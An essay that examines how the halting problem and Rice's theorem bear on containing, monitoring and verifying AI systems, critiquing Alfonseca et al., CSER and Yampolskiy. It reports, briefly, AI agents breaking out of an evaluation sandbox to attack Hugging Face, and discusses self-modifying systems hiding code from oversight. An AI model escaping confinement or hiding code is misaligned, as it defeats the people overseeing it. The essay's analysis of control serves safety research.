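# Can a program's behaviour be predicted approximately? Undecidability and its bearing on real AI systems

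## What the halting problem and Rice's theorem say

Computability theory studies which problems a computer could solve with unlimited time and memory. One of its classic results is that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends this to almost every question about what a program computes. Both proofs depend on several conditions, and removing one can greatly change what an algorithm can predict. Popular accounts often leave these conditions out and combine the two results as "no algorithm can predict what programs will do".

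Both results are about *predictors*, algorithms that take a program (and perhaps an input for it) and output a claim about what the program will do.

### Programs as texts

A predictor works from the program's text, a finite string of symbols. Turing (1936) made this exact in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, which describes an abstract machine with a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads one square, and a finite table of instructions fixes what it writes there, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing showed how to write this table as a string of letters and then turn the letters into digits. In his coding, a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever has a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117.

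Once programs are encoded as numbers, one program can take another as its input. Turing used this to construct a *universal machine*, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and prints whatever that machine would print. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine, except that its memory is limited.

"No algorithm" in these theorems means "no Turing machine". Nobody can strictly prove that Turing machines capture everything people would count as an algorithm, and Turing conceded that the arguments for this are "appeals to intuition". The evidence is good, though. The logician Alonzo Church arrived at a very different definition at about the same time, and it covers the same functions. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues from physics for a stronger claim, that no physical device can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. On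 this view, a quantum computer may be much faster but can't compute anything more. If that is right, neither better hardware nor a more intelligent predictor can get around the theorems.

### The halting problem

The *halting problem* is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. A family of yes-or-no questions is *decidable* if a single algorithm answers all of them correctly, each in finite time, and *undecidable* if no algorithm does. The halting problem is undecidable.

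For the proof, suppose that a predictor H always answers and is always right, so that H(p, x) returns "halts" or "runs for ever" for any program p and input x. We can then write a program q that takes the text of any program p as input and computes H(p, p), the prediction for p running on its own text. If the result is "halts", q goes into an endless loop, and if it is "runs for ever", q stops. When q runs on its own text, it therefore loops if H(q, q) is "halts" and stops if H(q, q) is "runs for ever". H is wrong about q either way, which contradicts the assumption, so no such H exists.

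*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the argument in this form. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey published an even shorter one in a letter to *The Computer Journal* (Strachey, 1965). Turing had explained a proof to him in a railway carriage in 1953, but Strachey promptly forgot the details and was left feeling that it must be long or complicated. The version he eventually worked out needs a routine of two instructions.

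The proof constructs the program q to defeat the predictor H, and a different predictor would need a different q. No single program defeats every predictor. For any one program and input, the true answer is either "halts" or "runs for ever", so one of the two trivial predictors that always give the same answer is right. Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable, though the family can be fairly narrow. Hamkins and Nenu note that the problem remains undecidable when the program is a single universal one and only the input varies, because the input can then contain any program.

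The proof also depends on H returning an answer. If H never answers whether q halts when run on q, then q waits for H forever, and H has made no false claim. The proof therefore shows that every predictor gives a wrong answer or no answer in at least one case, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Textbooks credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper contains neither the name "halting problem" nor this self-referential proof. The proof is in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the name first appeared in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing's machines compute the endless digits of real numbers, so he didn't need them to halt. He did prove nearly the same theorem, that no machine can determine, for an arbitrary machine, whether it ever prints a given symbol. Any program can be altered to print a special symbol just before it halts, which turns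 a question about halting into one about printing. It can also be altered to halt when, and only when, it prints a given symbol, which turns a question about printing into one about halting. A predictor for either question would therefore give a predictor for the other, so deciding whether a program ever prints 7 is exactly as hard as the halting problem.

Programs less contrived than q can also be hard to predict. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a program that searches for pairs of primes differing by two and prints a digit for each pair it finds. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs, so nobody knows whether this program will go on printing for ever, even though it would be only a few lines long.

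### Confirming and deciding

Running a program and waiting will eventually show that it halts, if it does, but can never show that it runs for ever, because a program that has run for a billion steps may stop at the next one. A property is *confirmable* (the textbook term is "computably enumerable") if some procedure eventually outputs "yes" for every program that has it and never outputs "yes" for a program that lacks it. Halting is confirmable. Running for ever is not, because if it were, one could decide the halting problem by running the two confirming procedures side by side until one of them output "yes". By the same reasoning, a property is decidable exactly when both it and its opposite are confirmable.

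Some programs that run for ever are easy to catch. Hamkins and Nenu observe that a repeating loop is recognisable when it occurs, because a machine that returns to exactly the same configuration, with the same state and the same tape, must repeat the same steps. The programs that escape detection run for ever without repeating, such as a search through larger and larger numbers, which needs more and more memory. A machine with a fixed memory has only finitely many configurations, so it must eventually stop or repeat. Its halting problem is therefore decidable in principle, though the number of configurations may be astronomical.

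### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to nearly all questions about the function a program computes. The definitions here slightly simplify those in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026). Let φ_e be the function that program e computes, so that φ_e(x) is the output of e on input x, and is undefined if e never stops on x. A property P of programs is *behavioural* if it depends only on this function, so that whenever φ_e = φ_f, either both e and f have P or neither does. P is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial behavioural property P is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program e and always stop with the correct answer on whether e has P.

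Wikipedia's article *Rice's theorem* lists some questions that the theorem shows no general method can answer, such as whether a program stops on input 0, returns the same value for every input, or computes the same function as another given program.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, treated programs slightly differently, as devices for listing numbers, and considered properties of the set of numbers a program lists. "Ever prints 7" is one of the simplest such properties. Rice explained his theorem as saying that no general method extracts from a program "any information about the set" that it lists. He added that special methods will exist for particular functions, a qualification that later retellings tend to omit.

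The usual proof converts a predictor for P into a predictor for halting. For example, suppose D decides whether a program ever prints 7. To find out whether program a halts on input i, we write a program t that runs a on i with all printing switched off and then prints 7. If a halts on i, t prints 7; if a runs for ever, t never reaches that step. D's output on t therefore determines whether a halts on i. We never have to run t, because D needs only its text.

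The general case works the same way. Assume that a program that never outputs anything lacks P (if it has P, argue about the opposite of P instead), and pick some program b that has P. Let t run a on i and then behave like b on whatever input t received. If a halts on i, t computes the same function as b and so has P; otherwise, t computes nothing and lacks P.

Brossard's preprint gives a different proof, with no self-reference in the construction, and checks it with Rocq, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument. It starts from polynomial equations in whole numbers, such as x² − y² − z² − 1 = 0. For each equation, Brossard writes two programs that search through all possible values for a solution. If the search succeeds, one program goes on to behave like a program with P and the other like a program without it. If the equation has no solution, both search for ever and compute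 the same empty function. A correct predictor for P would therefore give the two programs different verdicts when the equation has a solution and the same verdict when it doesn't. No algorithm can tell these cases apart for every equation (this is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem). The proof still depends on self-reference indirectly, because the result about equations, which Brossard imports from an existing library, goes back to the halting problem. But it shows that undecidability also arises for programs that don't run their own predictor, in this case programs that search for solutions to equations.

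### Behaviour and text

Whether a program has fewer than 100 lines is a property of its text, and a predictor can decide it by counting. Rice's theorem does not apply, because a five-line program and a five-thousand-line program may compute the same function. Many practical checks also work on a program's text. In many programming languages, a type checker inspects the source code and rejects programs that break certain rules. The rules guarantee that accepted programs will run without a certain class of errors, but the checker also rejects some programs that would have run without those errors.

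"Behavioural" in Rice's sense is also narrower than the everyday word. A footnote in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* has the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on input 1776. This is about what happens when the program runs, and yet it is plainly decidable: run it for seven steps. Two programs can compute the same function at different speeds, so the number of steps is not a behavioural property, and neither is the amount of memory used. (Fox disputes, for related reasons, that the theorem settles whether an arbitrary AI system is "contained" or "moral".)

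Some of the properties that fall under the theorem are confirmable and some are not, and Rice's paper does much to distinguish them. "Ever prints 7" is confirmable, by running the program and waiting for a 7. Rice proved that any confirmable property which some program has must also belong to a program that prints only finitely many numbers, and to every program that prints those numbers and others besides. So if a program that prints nothing has a confirmable property, every program has it, because there are no particular numbers that the others must print. "Never prints 7" is true of the program that prints nothing and false of some others, so it is not confirmable. The same holds for every non-trivial property that a program can have by doing nothing, which includes every non-trivial guarantee of the form "this program will never do such-and-such".

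Rice's own proof of his theorem uses the same facts. If P were decidable, both P and its opposite would be confirmable. The program that prints every number would then need to have both, which is impossible.

### Five demands on a predictor

So no algorithm can predict programs if it has to meet all five demands at once. Dropping any one of them changes the question, and the answer depends on which one is dropped.

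1. It must work for every program. Someone who builds software can choose which programs to build: programs that come with a proof of correctness, programs in a restricted form, or programs with finitely many states. For some of these classes a perfect predictor exists. For others it does not, and a single universal program with freely varying input is already too much. What matters is which programs are left.

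2. It must work for every input. Dropping this demand alone achieves little, because "halts on input 0" is itself a non-trivial behavioural property and hence undecidable. It achieves much more if the program is known to stop. Then one can run it on the inputs of interest, and the difficulty shifts to how far the results carry over to inputs that nobody tried.

3. It must always give an answer. If "don't know" is allowed, a predictor that is never wrong is trivial to write, since it can output "don't know" every time. The question becomes how large a share of programs it can answer for.

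4. It must never make an error. A predictor that outputs "halts" every time always answers, and it is right about every program that halts. Here the question is how low the error rate can go, and over which collection of programs one measures it. A predictor might also output a probability in place of a yes or no, which calls for another standard of success: whether events with a forecast probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time.

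5. It must cover unlimited running time. "Ever halts" has no deadline. With a *time budget* of T steps the question is whether the program halts within T steps, and this is decidable for every program and every input, by running the program for T steps and looking. What remains open is the cost, that is, whether a predictor can get the answer in far fewer than T steps. (Limiting the predictor's own running time while leaving the program's unlimited would only make its task harder.)

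## The argument that advanced AI is unpredictable in principle

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the halting problem to advanced AI and concluded that no algorithm can block a superintelligence when, and only when, it would harm people. They take the word "superintelligence" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for an entity smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom had surveyed ways of controlling such an entity, such as cutting its links to the outside world or giving it benign goals, and had described how each could backfire. Alfonseca and colleagues assume the best case, in which the machine is perfectly isolated while experts test it, and ask whether the experts could be sure of deciding correctly when to let it out.

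### From halting to harm

In their model, a superintelligent machine is a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. Containing it takes two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm and blocks the run if the result is "true". Control is easy to write once Harm exists, so containment depends on whether Harm can exist. Harm is a predictor in the sense of the last section.

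To show that it cannot exist, Alfonseca and colleagues write a program called HaltHarm. Its input is the description of a Turing machine T together with an input I for that machine, and it has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Execute HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

A Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so the first step harms nobody. HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T halts on I. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) would therefore return "true" exactly when T halts on I, and a correct Harm would solve the halting problem. Since the halting problem is undecidable, the harming problem is too (Theorem 1).

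The proof is sound, and it is essentially the earlier proof that "ever prints 7" is undecidable, with harm in place of printing. It doesn't depend on intelligence, so if we replace HarmHumans() with a routine that deletes a file, it also shows that no algorithm can decide which laptop programs will delete a file.

Theorem 1 assumes that harm has an exact definition in a programming language, and that a program causes it by calling a routine that anyone can recognise. Nobody has such a definition, so the assumption helps whoever wants to contain the machine. It also makes HaltHarm itself easy to contain. A monitor could let the program run and stop it when it reaches the call to HarmHumans(). This works whether or not T halts, because the program does no harm while T is running. Corollary 3, the paper's final result, does not rule out such a monitor, because Control as Alfonseca and colleagues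 define it must allow or forbid the whole run before it starts.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses the same construction to study a gatekeeper who must decide whether a program written by an AI assistant may run. As with "never prints 7", breaking the rule "never open the safe" is confirmable but obeying it is not. For some other rules, neither is confirmable. One such rule is that a report the program publishes must read the same whichever of two secret memos the program has seen. If one version stops short of the other, an observer can't tell whether it is finished or the program is still writing it. Another is that every customer must eventually get an answer. Much real harm probably resembles breaking these last two rules more than it resembles opening a safe, especially when it builds up from many steps that look harmless individually. A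 monitor is of limited use against such harm because it is hard to recognise, a problem that HaltHarm doesn't illustrate.

Alfonseca and colleagues also say that Harm would have to simulate R on D, since it must not hurt anyone while finding out what R does. This is a mistake, because a predictor can reason from a program's text without running it, as a type checker does. The mistake doesn't affect the undecidability result, since Theorem 1 covers all predictors.

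### What the argument assumes about superintelligence

Theorem 1 is about programs in general. Assumption 2 connects it to superintelligence by taking R and the state of the world to be "arbitrarily complex". R must therefore be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and D must include every input that such a machine could receive. R's language must also contain HarmHumans(). It follows that the containment problem is incomputable (Corollary 3), meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

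Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change will need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They think programs simple enough for formal verification would be too weak for this work. They also cite Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine.

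As that remark suggests, the assumption is wrong because being able to simulate any machine is not enough to make harm undecidable. Suppose a program accepts any T and I, simulates T on I, prints the result if there is one, and has no other way of affecting anything. This program is universal, and no algorithm can determine for every input whether it will halt. Yet it never deletes a file, whatever the input, and this can be shown from its text alone. Harm becomes undecidable when it depends on the outcome of the simulation, as in HaltHarm. More exactly, there has to be a computable procedure that turns each pair (T, I) into an input D on which R does harm if and only if T halts on I.

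Such a recipe exists if R runs whatever program it receives, including programs that call HarmHumans(). But that is a kind of obedience, which has little to do with intelligence. Suppose someone gives an AI agent a program and tells it to run the program and then delete a customer database when the program finishes. If the agent always complies, predicting whether it will delete the database requires predicting whether the program halts. If the agent always refuses to delete databases, the prediction is trivial. Both agents may be equally capable. Corollary 3 depends on what the machine is disposed to do with arbitrary programs, but Assumption 2 covers only what it is able to do.

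The other half of the assumption is that there is no upper limit on the length of the input. A given machine will receive only one input history, but nobody knows in advance which, so a predictor has to cover many possible inputs. If these have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and the problem is decidable because some finite table lists all the right answers, even if nobody knows how to fill it in. Assuming unlimited length is a reasonable idealisation when the real limit is so large that nobody could build the table, but then the obstacle is the table's size.

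Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions remain possible, but say the error rate can at best be arbitrarily small but still positive. Corollary 3 doesn't quite support the claim that the rate must be positive. Like the halting theorem, it shows only that every predictor fails on at least one instance, and an error rate also requires a way of counting instances.

They also point out that people run billions of programs every day without formal guarantees, confident for practical purposes that none is a troublesome case. They write that computability theory cannot answer whether such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They doubt it would be, because assumptions about later behaviour are harder to justify for systems that adapt through machine learning. That worry is reasonable, but it does not depend on the halting problem being undecidable.

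### Particular programs and all their inputs

Many popular accounts presented the paper as showing that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge answered them in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which mainly argues that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, while engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, and engineers have formally verified that an operating system is correctly implemented.

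The reply also disputes Assumption 2, arguing that builders could design an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. People could in principle simulate any program by hand, but hardly anyone would call people unpredictable in principle for that reason, since the procedures they actually follow have some logic to them. The reply ends by cautioning that complex programs can still have unintended consequences, which CSER regards as a great potential source of risk.

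CSER is right that no single case is undecidable, since, as with halting, one of the two constant answers must be correct. But we may not know which one. Pérez-Acle gives an example much like the search for pairs of primes in the last section. A program goes through the even numbers looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody knows whether it is. A mathematician might still settle the conjecture, which would also settle whether the program is safe.

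One limit applies to single programs, but only relative to a fixed method of checking. Suppose we fix a system of *certificates*, which are finite, machine-checkable pieces of evidence that a program will never open the safe, and suppose the system never certifies a program that does open it. We can then write a program that searches every possible certificate for one that certifies this very program, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would open the safe, and the system would have certified a program that opens it. So no such certificate exists. The program searches for ever and never opens the safe, but the system can't certify it. Pérez-Acle shows that such a program need only be slightly longer than the system's rules.

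This is less damaging than it sounds, because the last paragraph showed that the program is safe. That argument assumed the system is sound, and anyone who accepts the assumption can add it to the system as a new rule. The new system certifies this program but fails to certify another safe one. Every fixed method therefore fails to certify some safe programs, although some other method could certify each of them.

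Theorem 1 holds even for a single known program whose inputs vary freely. That program, HaltHarm, has only two steps and takes T as part of its input. An engineer could understand it completely and still have no algorithm that decides for each input whether it will do harm. CSER's reply leaves out the input. It presents the argument with a short program that runs another program, `program2`, and then calls an unsafe function. Because `program2` is part of the short program's text, each halting question needs a new program, and a reader naturally concludes that the difficulty comes from arbitrary programs.

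An AI agent has one fixed text at any given time, but it takes in web pages, emails and code that strangers have written. So "we only study particular programs" isn't a sufficient answer, because the particular program may be of the HaltHarm type or of the type that never deletes a file on any input. CSER's remark that an AI need not execute arbitrary subroutines addresses this difference, and it seems to be the stronger part of the reply. Engineers still have to show that their own agent is of the safe type. An agent that writes code and runs it on request, with access to anything valuable, is closer to HaltHarm than to CSER's example of a program that prints one sentence.

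CSER also says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This may well be true of software in general, but the effort can be small. The Goldbach program is only a few lines long, and a developer could build an agent that runs any code it receives simply through carelessness.

### Yampolskiy: no verification without prediction

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader claim. Alfonseca and colleagues quote a 2012 paper of his, which holds that nobody should ever let an AI out of its confinement. In an interview for the podcast *The Great Simplification*, recorded on 1 September 2026, he argued that safety testing depends on anticipating what a system might do. Testers of a flight-scheduling program can list the edge cases, such as a departure after the date on which the traveller needs to arrive.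 They can't list what a system that does new physics might invent, so they can't verify that its inventions will be harmless. He says that guaranteeing control would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however capable the AI becomes and whoever attacks it. He compares this to perpetual motion, and he wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence but welcomes narrow tools.

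At the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul, he added that real control would mean predicting a system's specific actions as well as its general behaviour, and that nobody can do this (Viet Nam News, 2026, *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks*). *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of disagreements about AI risk, reconstructs further premises from an earlier podcast interview: that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, that formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, and that a system that modifies itself can keep parts of its code elsewhere, where no guarantee about the system covers them.

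Yampolskiy's argument is weakest where it moves from prediction to verification. Verifying that a program has a property requires predicting only that property. Nobody can say which prime factors a program will find for a number several hundred digits long, but anyone can quickly check the answer by multiplying the factors together. Someone can prove that a sorting program always returns its list in order without having seen any of the lists. Yampolskiy's conclusion might still hold if the only property that mattered were "does nothing harmful" and harm were as hard to define as it seems. But the difficulty would then come mostly from defining harm, not from being unable to predict each action.

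The comparison with perpetual motion is also misleading. Physics rules out every perpetual motion machine, but the theorems rule out only an algorithm that tells safe programs from unsafe ones in every case. No theorem rules out safe programs themselves, and some programs are plainly safe.

The premise about code kept elsewhere is better. A proof about a program's text covers only that text. If the program later loads instructions from a file or a website, a proof about its behaviour has to cover any instructions it might load. This is again the case of a fixed program with unlimited inputs.

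Yampolskiy's written work is more qualified than his interviews. In a paper on the controllability of AI, he remarks in passing that controlling deterministic systems is a much easier problem and solvable in theory. The halting problem is about deterministic machines, and HaltHarm is deterministic, so he can't be relying on undecidability there. Berlinski's *Is the AI control problem insoluble?* quotes him as saying that the limits are no excuse for safety researchers to give up, and that AI can be made safer in proportion to the effort. Yampolskiy's case for a ban also assumes that nothing short of complete safety is acceptable when humanity's existence is at stake. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, and computability theory has no bearing on it.

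Yampolskiy also takes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as evidence for his view. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a security evaluation that should have kept them isolated, and he says he predicted such escapes in a 2012 publication. The break-in is evidence that existing confinement fails in practice, but it doesn't show whether better confinement is possible.

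### Systems that rewrite themselves

A version of the argument from 2026 extends it to AI systems that change their own code. Let Φ be a rule that takes the text of a program and returns the text of its successor, and let P be a safety property. We ask whether the step preserves the program's status, meaning that the program and its successor both have P or both lack it. The argument makes three assumptions:

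- Programs that compute the same function have successors that compute the same function.
- A program that never outputs anything lacks P, and so does its successor.
- At least one program that has P loses it in the step.

Under these assumptions "keeps its status" is itself a non-trivial behavioural property, so by Rice's theorem it is undecidable.

This much is correct, but it doesn't imply the argument's further claim that no algorithm can decide whether a system's next version will be safe, even when we know the present one is. In the argument's own example, P is "answers on every input", and Φ removes the program's answers to every input except 0. No successor has P, so anyone who knows that the present program has P also knows that the next one won't. The only undecidable question left is whether the present program has P, and Rice's theorem already implies that this is undecidable.

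A better version of the claim concerns systems that write their own successors. If a system may write any program as its successor, then judging the successor means judging an arbitrary program, and knowing that the present system is safe doesn't help. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a similar question about the relation between an agent and a proposed modification to it. Its constructions use a theorem of Stephen Kleene's that lets a program refer to its own text. But a system needn't accept every successor that it could write. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its code only after finding a proof that the change raises its expected utility, so it will pass up good changes that it cannot prove to be good. A similar design could require a proof of safety, if someone could define safety.

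The 2026 version also covers AI systems that supervise other AI systems. A supervisor weaker than the system it audits will see only part of that system's behaviour and may miss violations in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to see everything must itself be a general, self-modifying AI, so it will also need a supervisor. The top supervisor is always uncertified, however many levels are added.

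Both halves depend on assumptions that a designer can avoid. The claim that a weak supervisor has blind spots assumes that it sees only the system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. Such a supervisor does have blind spots, because a program could behave well on every input in the set and badly on all others. But a supervisor can also read the program's text, which may let it establish something about every input at once. The claim about strong supervisors assumes that they rewrite themselves, but a builder could freeze their code. A supervisor also does not always have to be as strong as the system it audits. Checking a proof is a simple mechanical task that always finishes, so a small proof checker can check a proof about a much more complicated program, provided that someone or something has found the proof.

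### Finite machines of unlimited size

An obvious objection is that real computers are finite. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. But they point out that one can construct provably aligned models from a finite set of provably aligned operations, and they give particular attention to machines that are certain to halt. According to the 2026 version of the argument, which cites a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, restricting AI to finite, halting machines moves the difficulty without removing it.

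By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether that sentence is true in all finite structures. First-order logic is the formal language of "every", "some", "and", "not" and named relations. A *finite structure* is a finite collection of objects and the relations that hold between them, such as twelve people and a record of who has phoned whom. The sentence "Everyone has phoned someone" is true in some finite structures of this kind and false in others.

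The proof uses the halting problem. For any machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete record of a halting run. It specifies what each square of the tape holds at each moment, that each moment follows from the one before by M's instructions, and that M halts at the last moment. If M halts, the sentence is true in some finite structure large enough to hold this record. If M never halts, the sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. An algorithm that could tell which sentences are true in all finite structures could therefore check this negation and decide whether M halts.

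Every structure in this argument is finite, but there is no limit on their size. The undecidability comes from this unlimited size, just as it comes from unlimited running time in the halting problem. If we fix the size, an algorithm can check every case, since there are only finitely many ways for given relations to hold among, say, twelve objects. Under the 2026 argument too, safety is decidable for any one fixed finite structure. A computer with a given amount of memory corresponds to one such structure, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not make any question about it undecidable.

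The theorem would matter to a developer who wanted an algorithm that could determine whether any given system meets any given specification on every computer, however large. No such algorithm exists, but the problem becomes decidable once a maximum size is set, even an absurdly large one. Without a maximum, there may still be a proof for a particular program that covers all sizes, like the proof that a sorting routine works on lists of any length.

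The 2026 argument is stronger when it addresses how much computation prediction requires. Chess has roughly 10^44 positions on the ordinary board, so one could in principle work out the correct move in each, but nobody will ever do it by going through them all. Checking a computer with a fixed amount of memory state by state is far less feasible, because the number of states doubles with every additional bit. Whether a method requiring less computation exists depends on the program and the property, and we can't determine this from Rice's theorem or Trakhtenbrot's.

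## Rough answers, random guesses and "don't know"

People who use a predictor rarely need an exact yes or no about every program. They might accept a rough estimate of how likely a program is to do harm, an answer that is usually right, or a predictor that sometimes outputs "don't know". If the predictor must handle every program, rough estimates and random guesses don't help, because an algorithm could turn either into an exact predictor. Allowing "don't know" helps a good deal, although for an undecidable property every such predictor gives no answer for infinitely many programs.

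### Estimates with a margin of error

HaltHarm, the program from the last section, runs a machine T on an input I and harms people only if T halts. It makes no random choices, so its probability of doing harm is 1 if T halts and 0 if T runs for ever. Suppose a predictor could estimate every program's probability of harm with an error of less than one half. Its estimate for HaltHarm would be above 1/2 if T halts and below 1/2 if it doesn't. Comparing the estimate with 1/2 would then decide the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such predictor exists. A predictor that always answers 1/2 is never off by more than one half.

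Other kinds of rough answer fail for the same reason. If a program deletes 3,000 files when T halts and none otherwise, a predictor that estimated the number of deleted files to within a thousand would also determine whether T halts.

These results are about the program's own probability of harm, not a forecaster's degree of belief. Someone who gives HaltHarm a 30% chance of doing harm is uncertain about T. HaltHarm's own probability of harm is either 0 or 1, so 30% is off by either 0.3 or 0.7. The forecaster may still be calibrated if about 30% of the programs that receive this forecast go on to do harm.

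If a program tosses coins, its probability of harm can lie between 0 and 1, and we can approximate it from below. We run the program for k steps under every possible sequence of coin tosses and add up the probabilities of the sequences that have led to harm so far. As k grows, this total rises towards the true probability and never passes it. So if the probability of harm is more than 30%, we can eventually confirm that. But we can't tell from the total how much further it will rise. For HaltHarm, it stays at 0 until T halts and then jumps to 1. No algorithm can compute, for every program, a bound on the remaining error that shrinks towards zero as k grows. If one could, we could wait until the bound fell below one half, and we would then have the estimator that cannot exist.

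Upper limits are harder still. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) showed that claims of the form "the probability is less than so much" are not even confirmable. One program in the paper tosses a coin until it lands heads, counts the tails, and runs an ordinary program Q with that number as input. Input 0 comes up with probability 1/2, input 1 with probability 1/4, and so on. If we add a harmful routine at the end, the probability of harm is less than 1 exactly when Q fails to halt on at least one input. Even a machine that could answer every halting question could only confirm such claims, not decide them.

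The same construction gives a single program whose probability of harm no algorithm can compute to arbitrary accuracy. If Q is a universal program, the first binary digit of this probability after the point is 1 if Q halts on input 0, the second is 1 if Q halts on input 1, and so on. A probability beginning 0.1011 would mean that Q halts on inputs 0, 2 and 3 but not on input 1. An algorithm that could compute any number of these digits would therefore solve the halting problem. An algorithm can approach the probability from below, but any digit that is still 0 may later change to 1.

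For restricted classes of programs, useful upper limits on the probability of halting may be available. *On the Termination Problem for Probabilistic Higher-Order Recursive Programs* (2018) gives a procedure that computes guaranteed upper limits for some programs in one such class. The paper leaves open whether any procedure could bring such limits as close as one likes to the true probability.

### Random and educated guesses

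Suppose now that the predictor itself tosses coins, and that on every program it outputs the correct yes or no with probability at least 2/3. Such a predictor would be useful, since taking the majority answer from 100 runs would leave an error rate below 1% on each program. But Pérez-Acle shows that it can't exist for an undecidable property, because a deterministic algorithm could use it to find the correct answer every time. For s = 1, 2, 3, ..., the algorithm runs the predictor for s steps under each of the 2^s possible sequences of s coin tosses, and records what share of them have produced "yes" and what share "no". It outputs the first answer whose share passes 1/2. This answer must be correct, because the wrong answer's share never exceeds 1/3, and the algorithm always reaches it, because the correct answer's share approaches a limit of at least 2/3.

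The argument works for any predictor whose chance of being right is above 1/2 on every program, so the figure of 2/3 isn't special. Guessing by coin toss gives a chance of exactly 1/2. The argument also puts no limit on computing time, and simulating a predictor that uses 100 tosses would take about 10^30 runs. Randomness may therefore make some predictions much faster, but it can't make an undecidable property decidable.

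This proof depends on the guarantee holding for each program separately. It does not rule out a predictor that is right about two thirds of all programs and always wrong about the rest.

A trained model is a more promising source of guesses. In Kang and Kim (2026), *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, a model proposes candidates, such as attacks on a program or proofs of a theorem, and a checker tests them one by one. Their theorem allows any computable method of proposing candidates and any computable rule for giving up. If the search outputs "yes" when a candidate passes and "no" when it gives up, every "yes" is correct. But if the problem is undecidable, infinitely many of the "no" answers are wrong. (If only finitely many were wrong, we could correct them with a table of exceptions, and the problem would be decidable.) A better model finds more of the attacks or proofs that exist within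 a given budget, so it makes fewer mistakes in practice. It doesn't make "no" reliable in general, because an unsuccessful search looks the same whether there is nothing to find or the search was too short.

Kang and Kim compare the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face with the mathematical proofs that OpenAI published in October. A mathematician hoping to find a proof loses only effort when the search fails, but someone defending a computer system hopes no attack exists and may take a failed search as evidence of safety. All the errors come from treating a failed search as a "no", so a program that answers "don't know" when its search fails never makes a false claim.

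### Certificates and "don't know"

An *abstaining predictor* is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer. A simple one for the rule "never open the safe" could search the program's text for an instruction that opens the safe. If there is none, and the program has no other way to open the safe, the predictor outputs "safe". Otherwise, it runs the program for a while and outputs "unsafe" if the safe opens and "don't know" if it doesn't.

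In a single-author preprint that relies mainly on standard results, Pérez-Acle describes such predictors as a pair of rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs. Each entry needs a certificate. For a program that opens the safe, this can be the number of steps it takes to do so, which one checks by running the program for that many steps. A category of programs has a complete rulebook exactly when it is confirmable, since one can search through all possible certificates until a valid one turns up. Both rulebooks can therefore be complete only if the rule is decidable.

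As the last section noted, we can confirm violations of "never open the safe" but not compliance with it, and we can confirm neither for the rules about customers and secrets. The rule that every customer must eventually get an answer shows why. Suppose a program simulates a machine for n steps when customer n arrives, and answers unless the machine has halted by then. If the machine never halts, every customer gets an answer. If it halts at step 50, customer 50 and everyone after them wait for ever. Confirming that this program keeps the rule would therefore mean confirming that the machine runs for ever. A second program makes every customer wait until the machine halts. It breaks the rule exactly when the machine runs for ever, so confirming a violation would mean confirming the same thing.

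To keep the secret, a program must publish the same report after either memo. Suppose a program publishes a 0 straight away after the first memo, but after the second publishes a 0 only if a simulated machine halts. This program leaks the secret exactly when the machine never halts. Conversely, a program that publishes the number of the memo it has seen, but only if the machine halts, keeps the secret exactly when the machine never halts.

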